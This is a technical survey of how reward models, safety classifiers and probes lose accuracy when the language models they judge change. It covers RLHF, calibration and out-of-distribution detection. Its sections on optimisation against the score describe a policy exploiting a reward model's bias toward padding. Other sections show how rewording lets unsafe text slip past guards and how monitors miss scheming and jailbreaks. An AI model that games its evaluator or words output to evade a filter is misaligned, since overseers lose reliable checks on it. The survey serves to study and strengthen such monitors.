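# Mismatch between safety filters or reward models and the language models they judge

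## What separate fitting means and how mismatch arises

Mismatch is the accuracy an evaluator loses when it is fitted to score one language model's output and then used to score a different model, or a later version of the same one. The evaluator may be a reward model, a safety classifier or a probe. A reward model gives each response a number, which developers use to train a language model or choose among its answers. A safety classifier labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and it becomes a filter when a company uses it to block the unsafe ones. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's internal activity instead of its text.

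Developers usually fit an evaluator after a language model exists, using responses from that model or others, and then leave the evaluator unchanged for a while. Meanwhile, they train the language model further, sometimes against the evaluator's scores, or replace it. If the evaluator becomes less accurate as a result, a filter passes more harmful text or blocks more harmless text, and a training run can push a model toward unwanted answers.

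### The usual sequence

A chatbot begins as a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The trained network assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses.

A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for fixing that, with three steps described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). First, contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, contractors ranked the models' outputs on some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. Third, OpenAI trained the tuned model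 with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that the reward model scores highly, on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still organises the subject around these steps, alongside newer stages such as on-policy distillation.

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give each one a mark, so the reward model learns from pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, turns pairs into numbers. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other. The model assumes

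$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and fitting means choosing the reward model's weights to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50% and a loss of 0.69. A lead of 2 for the preferred response raises the prediction to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13, while a lead of 2 for the wrong response gives a loss of 2.13. The formula uses only the difference between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing, and raw scores on different prompts are not comparable.

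For the reinforcement learning step the common algorithm is PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them, shifts probability toward the better-scoring ones and clips each shift so that no single update goes too far. The target is usually the score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

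Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the new policy is penalised for moving away from it. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that were rare under the old one. The penalty exists largely because of mismatch. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model has data.

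A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the language model. In best-of-N selection, the system samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt. Rejection sampling also selects the highest-scoring responses, but then fine-tunes the language model on them.

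More evaluators are used at deployment. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of fifteen successive versions of a social chat model, describes safety classifiers that automatically reject unsafe prompts and responses during conversations with users. A developer may also add a probe. The simplest probe takes the inner product $\langle v, h\rangle$ of a fixed direction $v$ and the model's internal activation vector $h$, and raises a flag when the result exceeds a threshold.

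*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave reasons for fitting the scorer separately that still hold. A person need not judge every interaction, engineers can swap in a better-trained policy while keeping the same reward model, and when something goes wrong they can ask whether the fault lies in the objective or in the behaviour. The paper proposed, however, that the reward model and the policy learn at the same time. In practice, engineers freeze the reward model first because it is convenient, and a fair amount of the mismatch comes from doing so.

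### Fitted error and deployed error

Call the model that supplied the evaluator's data $\pi_0$ and the current one $\pi_t$. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be 1 when the evaluator is wrong about a response and 0 when it is right. The fitted error is the average of $\ell$ over responses from $\pi_0$, the deployed error is the average over responses from $\pi_t$, and mismatch is the gap:

$$\text{mismatch} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}[\ell(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[\ell(x,y)].$$

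For a reward model, $\ell$ can be the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair of responses. Ackermann and colleagues write this loss under the supervised model and again under the current policy. The deep learning theory textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the same comparison the reward-model generalization gap.

An evaluator might err on 5% of plain answers and 40% of padded ones, which contain needless detail. If the model that supplied its data wrote 90% plain and 10% padded answers, the fitted error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. If the policy later drifts to an even split, the deployed error becomes 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%, and the mismatch is 14 percentage points. The evaluator's error rate on each kind of answer hasn't changed, so testing it on the old model's answers would still give 8.5%.

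Labelling more of the old model's answers may not fix the mismatch. Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited labels on the supervised model's responses lead only to the best reward model for those responses, not to the best one for the current policy's responses. They assume that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgement exactly. Some error is therefore unavoidable, and it adds least to the training loss where the data are thin. In the example, the data are thin for padded answers, which make up a tenth of the total. They illustrate the point with a network of four hidden units that learns a bumpy reward surface. It ranks samples well around the starting policy, but its accuracy falls quickly as the policy moves.

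*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion even for a reward model that fits its training data perfectly. Many different functions agree on any finite set of labelled responses, and nearly all of them are wrong somewhere else. Since labels cover a tiny share of the possible prompts and responses, a perfect fit to the labelled data does little to ensure accuracy outside it. Wide enough labelling would solve this problem in principle, but it would not solve the one Ackermann and colleagues describe unless the labels came from the right policy.

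### What counts as an error

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy on response pairs it was not trained on. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half, so random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 0.5.

A safety filter scores text and blocks anything above a threshold. A single error rate doesn't fully describe its performance, because it can both block safe text (a false positive) and pass unsafe text (a false negative). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. To compare evaluators without choosing a threshold, researchers report AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe example scores above a random safe one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

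AUROC depends only on how a filter ranks responses, so it can miss a mismatch that shifts every score. Suppose a filter blocks responses that score above 0.5. Two safe responses score 0.2 and 0.4, and two unsafe ones score 0.6 and 0.8, so the filter makes no mistakes. If a model update then lowers every score by 0.2, the ranking is still perfect and AUROC is still 1, but the filter now lets through the unsafe response that scores 0.4.

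Measuring calibration can reveal a mismatch between an evaluator and the model it judges. An evaluator is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives a 90% chance of being correct, about 90% are correct. To compute calibration error, researchers group predictions by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If only 70% of the answers in the 90% group are correct, that group's gap is 20 percentage points.

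### Four ways the gap opens

The plainest source is new text. A new version writes differently, or users bring new prompts, and the evaluator meets responses unlike those in its data. *CharacterFlywheel* gives an unusually clean view of this from production. The team refitted its reward model whenever a new batch of human preferences arrived, then tested each reward model on every batch. These are the accuracies on what it calls static chat data:

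| Reward model fitted on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October 2024 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November 2024 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December 2024 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

Each reward model scores between 0.72 and 0.74 on its newest batch and between 0.56 and 0.62 on later batches. Scores are lower on data from live, multi-turn conversations, where the September reward model gets 0.608 on its own batch and about 0.50 to 0.51 on later ones, about the same as guessing. Prompts and chat models both changed between batches, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop the chat model caused. It does show that a reward model's score on its own batch goes out of date within a month.

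Optimisation against the score is a nastier source, because the movement has a direction. A policy in training moves toward whatever the reward model overrates. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the stock example: annotators prefer detailed answers because the terse ones omit important qualifications, the reward model picks up length as a predictor, and training then produces length for its own sake. Very little bias is enough to start this. With the KL penalty in place, the best policy has an exact form,

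$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the earlier policy pads 10% of its answers, a reward model might score the padded ones just 0.11 higher, equivalent to predicting that they are preferred 53% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, a value that both Ackermann and colleagues and Malik and colleagues used, the formula then multiplies the odds of padding by nine, so the policy would pad half its answers. The KL divergence of this change is only about 0.5. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, but the arithmetic shows why a flaw too small to notice in a test set can end up dominating a policy.

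Best-of-N selection has the same effect without changing any weights. If 10% of a model's answers are padded, a set of 16 candidates contains at least one padded answer 81% of the time. An evaluator that scores every padded answer above every plain one would then select a padded answer. If its error rates on plain and padded answers stayed the same, the evaluator would be wrong about a third of the answers selected for users.

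Meta encountered the training form of this mismatch with the model's twelfth release. On user traffic, the reward model rated the new version's responses above the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65%. The win rate was only 43.7% under the companion reward model for internal traffic. In a live test with users, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and the share of people engaging barely changed. *CharacterFlywheel* describes this as overfitting to the reward model, and the team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement is a commercial target and a poor proxy for quality or safety, but that does little to weaken the example, because the reward model was built to predict engagement.

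A policy can change during training without becoming mismatched to its evaluator. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, against a judge's estimate of whether each answer was correct, and recorded the actual correctness of all 25,600 samples in each run. The judge had seen none of these answers during calibration, yet the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's real accuracy through 100 training steps. These runs were short, however, and questions with an answer key are easier to judge than open conversation. Since drift alone doesn't prove mismatch, evaluators have to be checked during training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, suggests tracking the distribution of scores, the rejection rate, disagreement among verifiers, and examples where an unusually high reward has weak independent support.

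Changed activations affect only evaluators that read a model's internals. After an update, the same response to the same prompt can produce a different vector $h$, while the probe's direction $v$ stays the same. If training rotates the direction in which the network represents a feature by 60 degrees, the product $\langle v, h\rangle$ falls to half its old value and may never reach a threshold fitted earlier. For probes, both averages in the definition of mismatch therefore run over activations as well as responses.

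The last source of mismatch can be present from the first day, when a generator and a filter were not designed for each other. If a chat model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and a filter misses 10% of unsafe text in general, random misses would let through unsafe answers amounting to 0.2% of the total. But both developers probably trained on the same obvious cases, so the unsafe answers the chat model still gives may be the kind the filter cannot detect. In the worst case all 2% get through, ten times the expected figure. The two models' knowledge can also differ. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, explains that the team started its reward models from chat model checkpoints so that both would draw on the same pretraining. A reward model with different knowledge might favour confident falsehoods.

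### Wrong labels and plain inaccuracy

An evaluator can be bad without any mismatch. In the padded-answers example, 8.5 of the 22.5 points were there from the start. *Llama 2* reports 63.2% accuracy for its helpfulness reward model and 64.5% for its safety reward model on Meta's own test sets, which came from the same stream of data as the training pairs. Much of that is the difficulty of close calls. On pairs where annotators marked one response as significantly better, the figures rise to 80.7% and 94.3%, and on pairs with a negligible difference they sink to about 55%. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put typical held-out accuracy at 60 to 75%. (Their term "objective mismatch" covers more ground, taking in the loose coupling between reward model, policy training and final evaluation.)

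Labels can also be wrong, or at least contested. *CharacterFlywheel* had three annotators judge each of a set of pairs and trained the reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. Measured against one randomly chosen annotator's label, the model's accuracy was 59.0% both before and after this training. Measured on the pairs where all three agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Noise in the labels had hidden a real improvement, and it could also hide a decline.

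This makes comparisons across datasets hard to interpret. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) fits reward models on one preference dataset and tests them on another, where accuracy drops. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, the sources of their responses and their instructions to annotators. One of the harmlessness datasets asks which response is safer, while another applies a list of responsible-AI criteria. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from unfamiliar text or from a different definition of harmlessness. The study acknowledges this and does not attribute the drop to a single cause. To isolate mismatch, an experimenter has to keep the labelling rule and the prompts fixed and change only the model that writes the responses.

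### Degrees of separation

Separate fitting is a matter of degree, and an evaluator can be close to its policy in one respect and far away in another.

Training data matches the judged model most closely when it is on-policy, meaning that the responses were sampled from that model. Off-policy responses come from anywhere else. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) argues that a preference model fitted to other models' responses cannot be expected to work on the target model's. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It fitted the same simple reward model to 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one, UltraFeedback. Two of the datasets gave reward models with fairly large margins between good and bad responses, but their comparisons connected poorly to the test distribution, and both did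 worse than a third dataset with better connections. A reward model can therefore be confident about responses unlike those it has to judge. Outside data may still be useful. Meta kept open-source preference data in the mix for *Llama 2*, saw no harm from it, and thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit.

A developer can train the evaluator from the policy's own checkpoint or from an unrelated base model, and Malik and colleagues found that this choice affects how well PPO works. The timing of evaluator training also varies. Ouyang and colleagues note that the reward-model and reinforcement-learning steps can be repeated indefinitely, though most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from PPO models. For *Llama 2*, the team received annotations weekly and collected new preferences on the latest chat model before each round of tuning, because the reward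 model's accuracy could degrade quickly on that model's output.

Some judges share layers with the model they judge. A probe, for example, relies on the layers of the model it reads for nearly all its computation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes furthest. This training method has no separate reward model and instead uses the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's as the reward. Mismatch persists even when the policy and the reward share weights because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, DPO learns only from comparisons collected earlier, and the policy can still drift away from them.

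Filters and reward models also differ in whether their scores feed back into the language model's training. A reward model's score does so directly. A filter used to block text often affects training indirectly. In *CharacterFlywheel*, for example, safety classifiers also screen the user traffic from which the team samples material for the next version, so their errors affect what the next model learns from. A guard model that a company downloads ready-made is the most separate from the policy in all these respects, because it is built from someone else's data and weights and isn't updated when the chat model changes.

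## Safety classifiers on text from models they were not trained on

Developers usually finish a ready-made guard model before the chat model it will filter exists, so they collect labelled examples of harmful and harmless responses from other models. The guard's performance on a new chat model depends on how closely that model's text resembles the collected text, and on how heavily the guard relies on features, such as phrasing, that vary between models.

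### Where the training data comes from

Most guards are language models fine-tuned to write a verdict. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) established this approach with a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters. The model takes a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the reply. It first writes "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as the score. For training data, the team took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset and replaced the original replies with new ones from an internal Llama checkpoint, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, the staff who probe models for weaknesses, then labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, marking 53% of the responses unsafe.

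Later guards are trained on responses from more models. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 86,759 items, of which 37,976 include a response. Most of the responses came from eight models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and three Dolphin models, which their maker had tuned not to refuse. The team added an instruction to each prompt to comply or refuse, and GPT-4 checked the results. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4's label for response harm matched the human majority 82% of the time. *Granite Guardian* (2024) names only three source models for one batch of 7,000 prompt-response pairs: two small IBM Granite models and Mixtral-8x7B.

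The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes 1.19 million samples, most of them labelled by a vote among Qwen models. According to the report, chat models with safety training seldom write anything unsafe, so the team had base models such as Qwen2.5-72B write the unsafe responses. Some developers disclose much less. A list of current guards in the safety benchmark *TRACE* (2026) gives only "in-house data" as the source for Llama Guard 4, so a company that downloads the model can't check whose writing it was trained on.

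Even a developer with full access to the chat model would struggle to collect its harmful outputs. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 responses, finding 1,000 harmful examples by random sampling means labelling a million responses. It is far cheaper to get harmful text from a model that complies on request. But that text is probably blunter than the harmful answers a well-trained chat model still gives, which may come wrapped in warnings. Rao and colleagues ran into a related problem when they examined an early classifier's mistakes in telling refusals from compliance. Most of the difficult categories were compliant answers with caveats, and the team had GPT-4 write more of them. (A developer can also work from the other end and tune the chat model to suit the filter.)

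### One guard, ten writers

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the first broad study of guard confidence, tested nine guards on twelve public datasets and found them overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). WildGuard's verdicts on jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training, were good, but its calibration error on them was 34.9%.

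Temperature scaling is a repair that takes little compute. It divides a guard's raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities, which pulls extreme confidence toward 50% without changing any verdict at a 50% threshold. Liu and colleagues chose the constant for each guard on one small dataset and applied it to the rest. Llama Guard's average error on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Like the guard, the correction is fitted to particular data and can fail on other data for the same reasons.

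The part of the study most relevant to mismatch grouped responses to jailbreak prompts by the chat model that wrote them. The ten chat models are all old now. The table gives F1 scores for three guards. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful responses that the guard flags).

| Guard | Source of its training responses | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Range of calibration error |
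|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Internal Llama checkpoints | 44.4% (Llama 2) | 74.6% (Koala) | 10.5–49.4% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Mistral | 31.2% (Llama 2) | 89.3% (Zephyr) | 22.2–40.8% |
| WildGuard | Several models | 80.0% (Llama 2) | 94.5% (Zephyr) | 9.2–37.3% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on a single model's responses generalise worse. The table is consistent with this, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Eight of the nine guards got their lowest F1 on Llama 2's responses, including the original Llama Guard, which was trained on Llama text. Llama 2 was a cautious model, and F1 falls when harmful responses are rare. A guard with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has an F1 of 90% if half the responses are harmful, but 64% if a tenth are. Some of the variation in F1 therefore probably reflects how often each chat model gave harmful responses. Two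 other guards that did well, both from the HarmBench project, had an unfair advantage because the project used the same data for validation when it fine-tuned them.

A cleaner comparison keeps the judged model fixed and changes only the source of the training responses. A second paper called *TRACE* (2026), unrelated to the benchmark, made this comparison with two detectors that read the judged model's layers. When the judged model was a Llama, the detector called Kelp reached an F1 of 0.916 after training on that model's responses, but only 0.605 after training on responses from InternLM, another open model. The paper's own detector was much less sensitive to the source. When it judged a Qwen model, it did as well after training on InternLM's responses as on Qwen's own, and its F1 was 0.023 lower after training on Llama's. The effect of training on another model's responses thus depends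 on the detector, and a developer can measure it only by testing on the judged model.

A guard tuned for one model can still work with others. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tuned a guard for AI agents against GLM-5 and used it unchanged with other models. The guard still reduced how often attacks succeeded, but how safe and useful each agent remained depended on its underlying model.

Reasoning models add a further complication because they produce a new kind of output, the long working notes they write before answering. The Qwen team had people label a test set of these notes and the answers that followed. Llama Guard 4 got an F1 of 59.3% on it and WildGuard got 71.4%, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, whose training data included reasoning text, got 84.0%. The Qwen team also set the labelling policy, so familiarity with reasoning text explains only part of that lead.

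### Calibration in 2026

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard that works differently. An ordinary guard predicts one word, the verdict. Their LLaDA-Guard instead hides some of the words in a response and estimates how well it can restore them, first on the assumption that the response is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is

$$s = \log p(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt},\text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt},\text{safe}),$$

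and a positive score means unsafe. Since every hidden word contributes, one alarming phrase should have less influence over the result.

LLaDA-Guard's calibration error averaged 8.75% over seven benchmarks, compared with 10.91% for WildGuard and 13.84% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3, from 2024, had the second-lowest error at 9.51%. Qwen3Guard ranked examples best overall, but its newer and much larger training set evidently did not give it better calibration.

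LLaDA-Guard's average covers a wide range, from 1.9% on one set of responses to 16.0% on a set of prompts. The response benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024, so these 2026 figures measure how guards handle text from older chat models.

A second model that predicts when the guard is wrong has the same weakness. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained several such predictors and tested them on 13 datasets they had not seen. They did better than assuming the guard is always right, but the lowest calibration error was still about 21%.

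### Verdicts that follow the prompt

Liu and colleagues also ran a test that needs no chat model. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a single space, and used three versions of Llama Guard to classify the responses. A blank response is harmless, so the correct verdict was always "safe". With safe prompts, the classifiers gave "safe" an average probability of 62 to 63%. With unsafe prompts, the average was 29.0% for Llama Guard, 21.5% for Llama Guard 2 and 16.4% for Llama Guard 3. The verdict on the response depended largely on the prompt, and this effect grew with each version.

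Lek and colleagues tested the same idea with real text. In each of 250 pairs, they attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. They then measured how much more often each guard called the response unsafe after the unsafe prompt.

| Guard | Average calibration error | Rise in "unsafe" verdicts on the same safe response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.75% | 6.0 points |
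| Llama Guard 3 | 9.51% | 20.8 points |
| WildGuard | 10.91% | 30.8 points |
| NemoGuard | 12.63% | 0.4 points |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.74% | 13.2 points |
| Qwen3Guard | 13.84% | 42.4 points |

Nvidia's NemoGuard and Google's ShieldGemma both use separate instruction templates for prompts and responses. ShieldGemma showed no rise, so the problem is evidently avoidable.

Prompt-following can cause a mismatch when the chat model improves. If a guard was trained on responses from a model that usually complied with harmful requests, it can score well by treating a harmful prompt as a sign of a harmful response. When a better chat model refuses those requests, the guard blocks its polite refusals. Balanced training data may not prevent this. Rao and colleagues paired their synthetic prompts with both refusals and compliant answers, and WildGuard's verdicts still moved by 30.8 points.

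### When only the wording changes

Two chat models can give the same answer in different words. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether rewording a response changes a guard's verdict. They had a small Qwen model paraphrase responses, used the same model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning, and scored the rest with six guards from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. They then counted the original responses that had at least one paraphrase with the opposite verdict.

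Among responses that a guard had confidently called safe, the share whose label changed after rewording was below 1% for every guard. Among those confidently called unsafe, it was between 36% and 75%, though this group probably contained few responses, since the figures for three guards were exactly 50%, 60% and 75%. For responses with uncertain scores, it ranged from 24% to 83%. Ordinary rewording therefore seldom makes a guard block text it was confident was safe, but quite often makes it let through text it would have blocked.

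Less familiar styles changed the guard's judgments more often. When the paraphrases imitated Shakespeare, legal documents, melodrama or pirates, between 6% and 49% of the confidently safe responses had a paraphrase that the guard called unsafe. Chat models don't usually write in such styles by default, but the result shows that distance from familiar style matters.

Changing the chat model could cause a safety filter to block harmless refusals, as two examples from the study show. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41. With the threshold at 0.5, it passes the first and blocks the second. Suppose a company replaces a chat model that uses the first sentence with one that uses the second, and both refuse the same 3% of requests. The filter will start blocking 3% of all traffic, even though the new model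 has done nothing harmful.

Some of the flips may have occurred because the paraphraser changed the meaning. When checked against human similarity ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs that the Qwen judge labeled equivalent met the study's standard for equivalence. A stricter confidence cutoff raised that to 92% but discarded most of the good paraphrases. One pair that passed turns "Don't let anyone in." into "Prevent any unauthorized access.", and there is some reason for a guard model to classify those differently. This objection doesn't apply to the two refusals, which come from a set that people wrote and checked.

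Newer evidence is more reassuring about English wording. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reworded instructions with typing errors, four AI-written styles and a human paraphrase. No general-purpose guard's verdicts flipped more than 1.4 percentage points above a placebo rate, and every guard whose verdicts changed at all was affected more by translating the instructions into another language. The two studies aren't directly comparable, however, because the newer one changes instructions, while Pinneri and Louizos change responses. Their count also rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 1% chance of flipping the verdict, ten of them would produce at least one flip about 10% of the time. In the newer study, polite, wordy phrasing still lowered the false-positive rate by 4.8 points for one small guard and raised it by 3.0 for another,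 so a developer can't predict even the direction of the effect without testing.

Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. This cut the average flip rate of the larger Llama Guard from 45% to 25%, made most of the guards slightly more accurate, and reduced calibration error by up to 40%. In the unfamiliar styles, though, flips among responses rated confidently safe rose from 6% to 10% for the larger Llama Guard and from 19% to 27% for the larger Granite Guardian.

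### Detecting unfamiliar text

A developer who can't make a guard reliable on new text may still be able to detect that the text is new, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The detector gives a high score to text unlike the training data, whether or not the text is harmful, and the developer adds that score to the guard's own score.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested detection of kinds of failure that were missing from the guards' training data. They had difficulty finding failures that commercial guards had never seen, so they trained their own guards on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out some kinds of failure. They then tested on seven datasets containing the missing kinds, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, scheming, insecure code, and lying about the use of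 software tools. They set each threshold so that the system flagged 1% of safe conversations similar to those in the training data.

Two detectors worked best. The first measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds the words hard to predict. The second uses the guard's internal activations. It records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the activation vectors for safe training conversations, then computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new vector $h$:

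$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matters because the data varies more in some directions than in others. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 5 along the first and 0.5 along the second. To combine a detector with the guard, the team multiplied the detector's score by a weight and added it to the guard's score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar failures, so they did not use the unfamiliar test sets for tuning.

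With Gemma 2 9B as the underlying model, the guard alone caught 90.8% of familiar failures and 38.8% of unfamiliar ones. Adding the Mahalanobis detector raised recall on unfamiliar failures to 44.8%, and using both detectors raised it to 45.7%. The largest gain was on jailbreaks, where recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0% with both detectors. On insecure code, it rose from zero to 0.6%. Five guards voting together did slightly worse than one because they tended to make the same mistakes.

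A small guard combined with both detectors did as well as a much larger guard in only one of the two model families. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard with both detectors caught 36.7% of unfamiliar failures, while a guard about 20 times larger caught 36.0% on its own. In the Gemma family, the 2-billion-parameter guard with both detectors caught 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the 27-billion-parameter guard alone.

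More varied training data helped on some test sets but not others. The team compared one guard trained on six extra kinds of failure with a group of six guards, each trained on one extra kind. The group was credited with a catch if any of its guards flagged the text. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the single guard caught 70% of the held-out scheming set, while the group caught 36%. On jailbreaks, the single guard did slightly worse than the group, catching 44% compared with 46%.

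The main drawback of the Mahalanobis detector is that it flags harmless text that is unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard and detector together flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut that to 7.6% and left recall on unfamiliar failures unchanged. Their test sets vary the kind of failure and the language, but none changes only the chat model. A new chat model could plausibly cause a similar rise in false alarms, and adding a few dozen checked samples of its ordinary output to the reference data would take little effort to try.

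### When harmful outputs are rare

A filter's flags can become much less reliable even if its behaviour on harmful and harmless text stays exactly the same. Let $\pi$ be the share of outputs that are harmful, $r$ the filter's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Take a filter with 95% recall and 1% false positives, and compare two chat models over 100,000 outputs each:

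| | 5% of outputs harmful | 0.1% of outputs harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 950 | 999 |
| Precision | 83% | 9% |
| Share of all verdicts that are wrong | 1.2% | 1.0% |

With the safer model, more than 90% of flags are false alarms. The overall error rate falls slightly, so a developer who tracks only that number will see an improvement. To restore 83% precision, the filter's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.02%, roughly one-fiftieth of its current value, with no loss of recall.

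How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If the filter only blocks the output, users lose about 1% of their harmless answers whether or not they use the safer chat model. If staff review each flag, low precision wastes their time, and if the company suspends flagged accounts, it punishes mostly innocent people.

The real rates of malicious queries and harmful outputs are hard to estimate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real traffic and reports precision at that rate, but acknowledges that the model's rate of bad behaviour may differ. A chat model that refuses most malicious queries will produce harmful outputs at a much lower rate, so the filter on its responses should be judged at that lower rate.

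The same arithmetic affects calibration. Suppose a guard learned from data in which half the responses were harmful, roughly the mix in Llama Guard's, and it correctly gives a response a 90% chance of being harmful. The evidence in the text favours harm by nine to one. If only 0.1% of the deployed model's outputs are harmful, the odds of harm before reading the text are 1 to 999, and the same evidence raises the probability to only 0.9%. LLaDA-Guard's conversion of scores into probabilities also assumes equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. The mix in the training data can change verdicts too. The Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made their guard more permissive on borderline text.

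### Testing a filter on the deployed model

A valid test of a safety classifier needs labelled samples of the deployed model's outputs, scored at the threshold used in deployment. Benchmark responses come from other models, and benchmarks usually contain far more harmful text than real traffic does.

The threshold matters because measures that average over all thresholds can hide failure at the one used in practice. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) examined classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a 1% false positive rate it cut one fine-tuned safety classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found a likely cause in a guard for images and text. With reasoning, 99.8% of the guard's scores were at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. At a 1% false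 positive rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A version that gave only the label had a calibration error of 4.3%.

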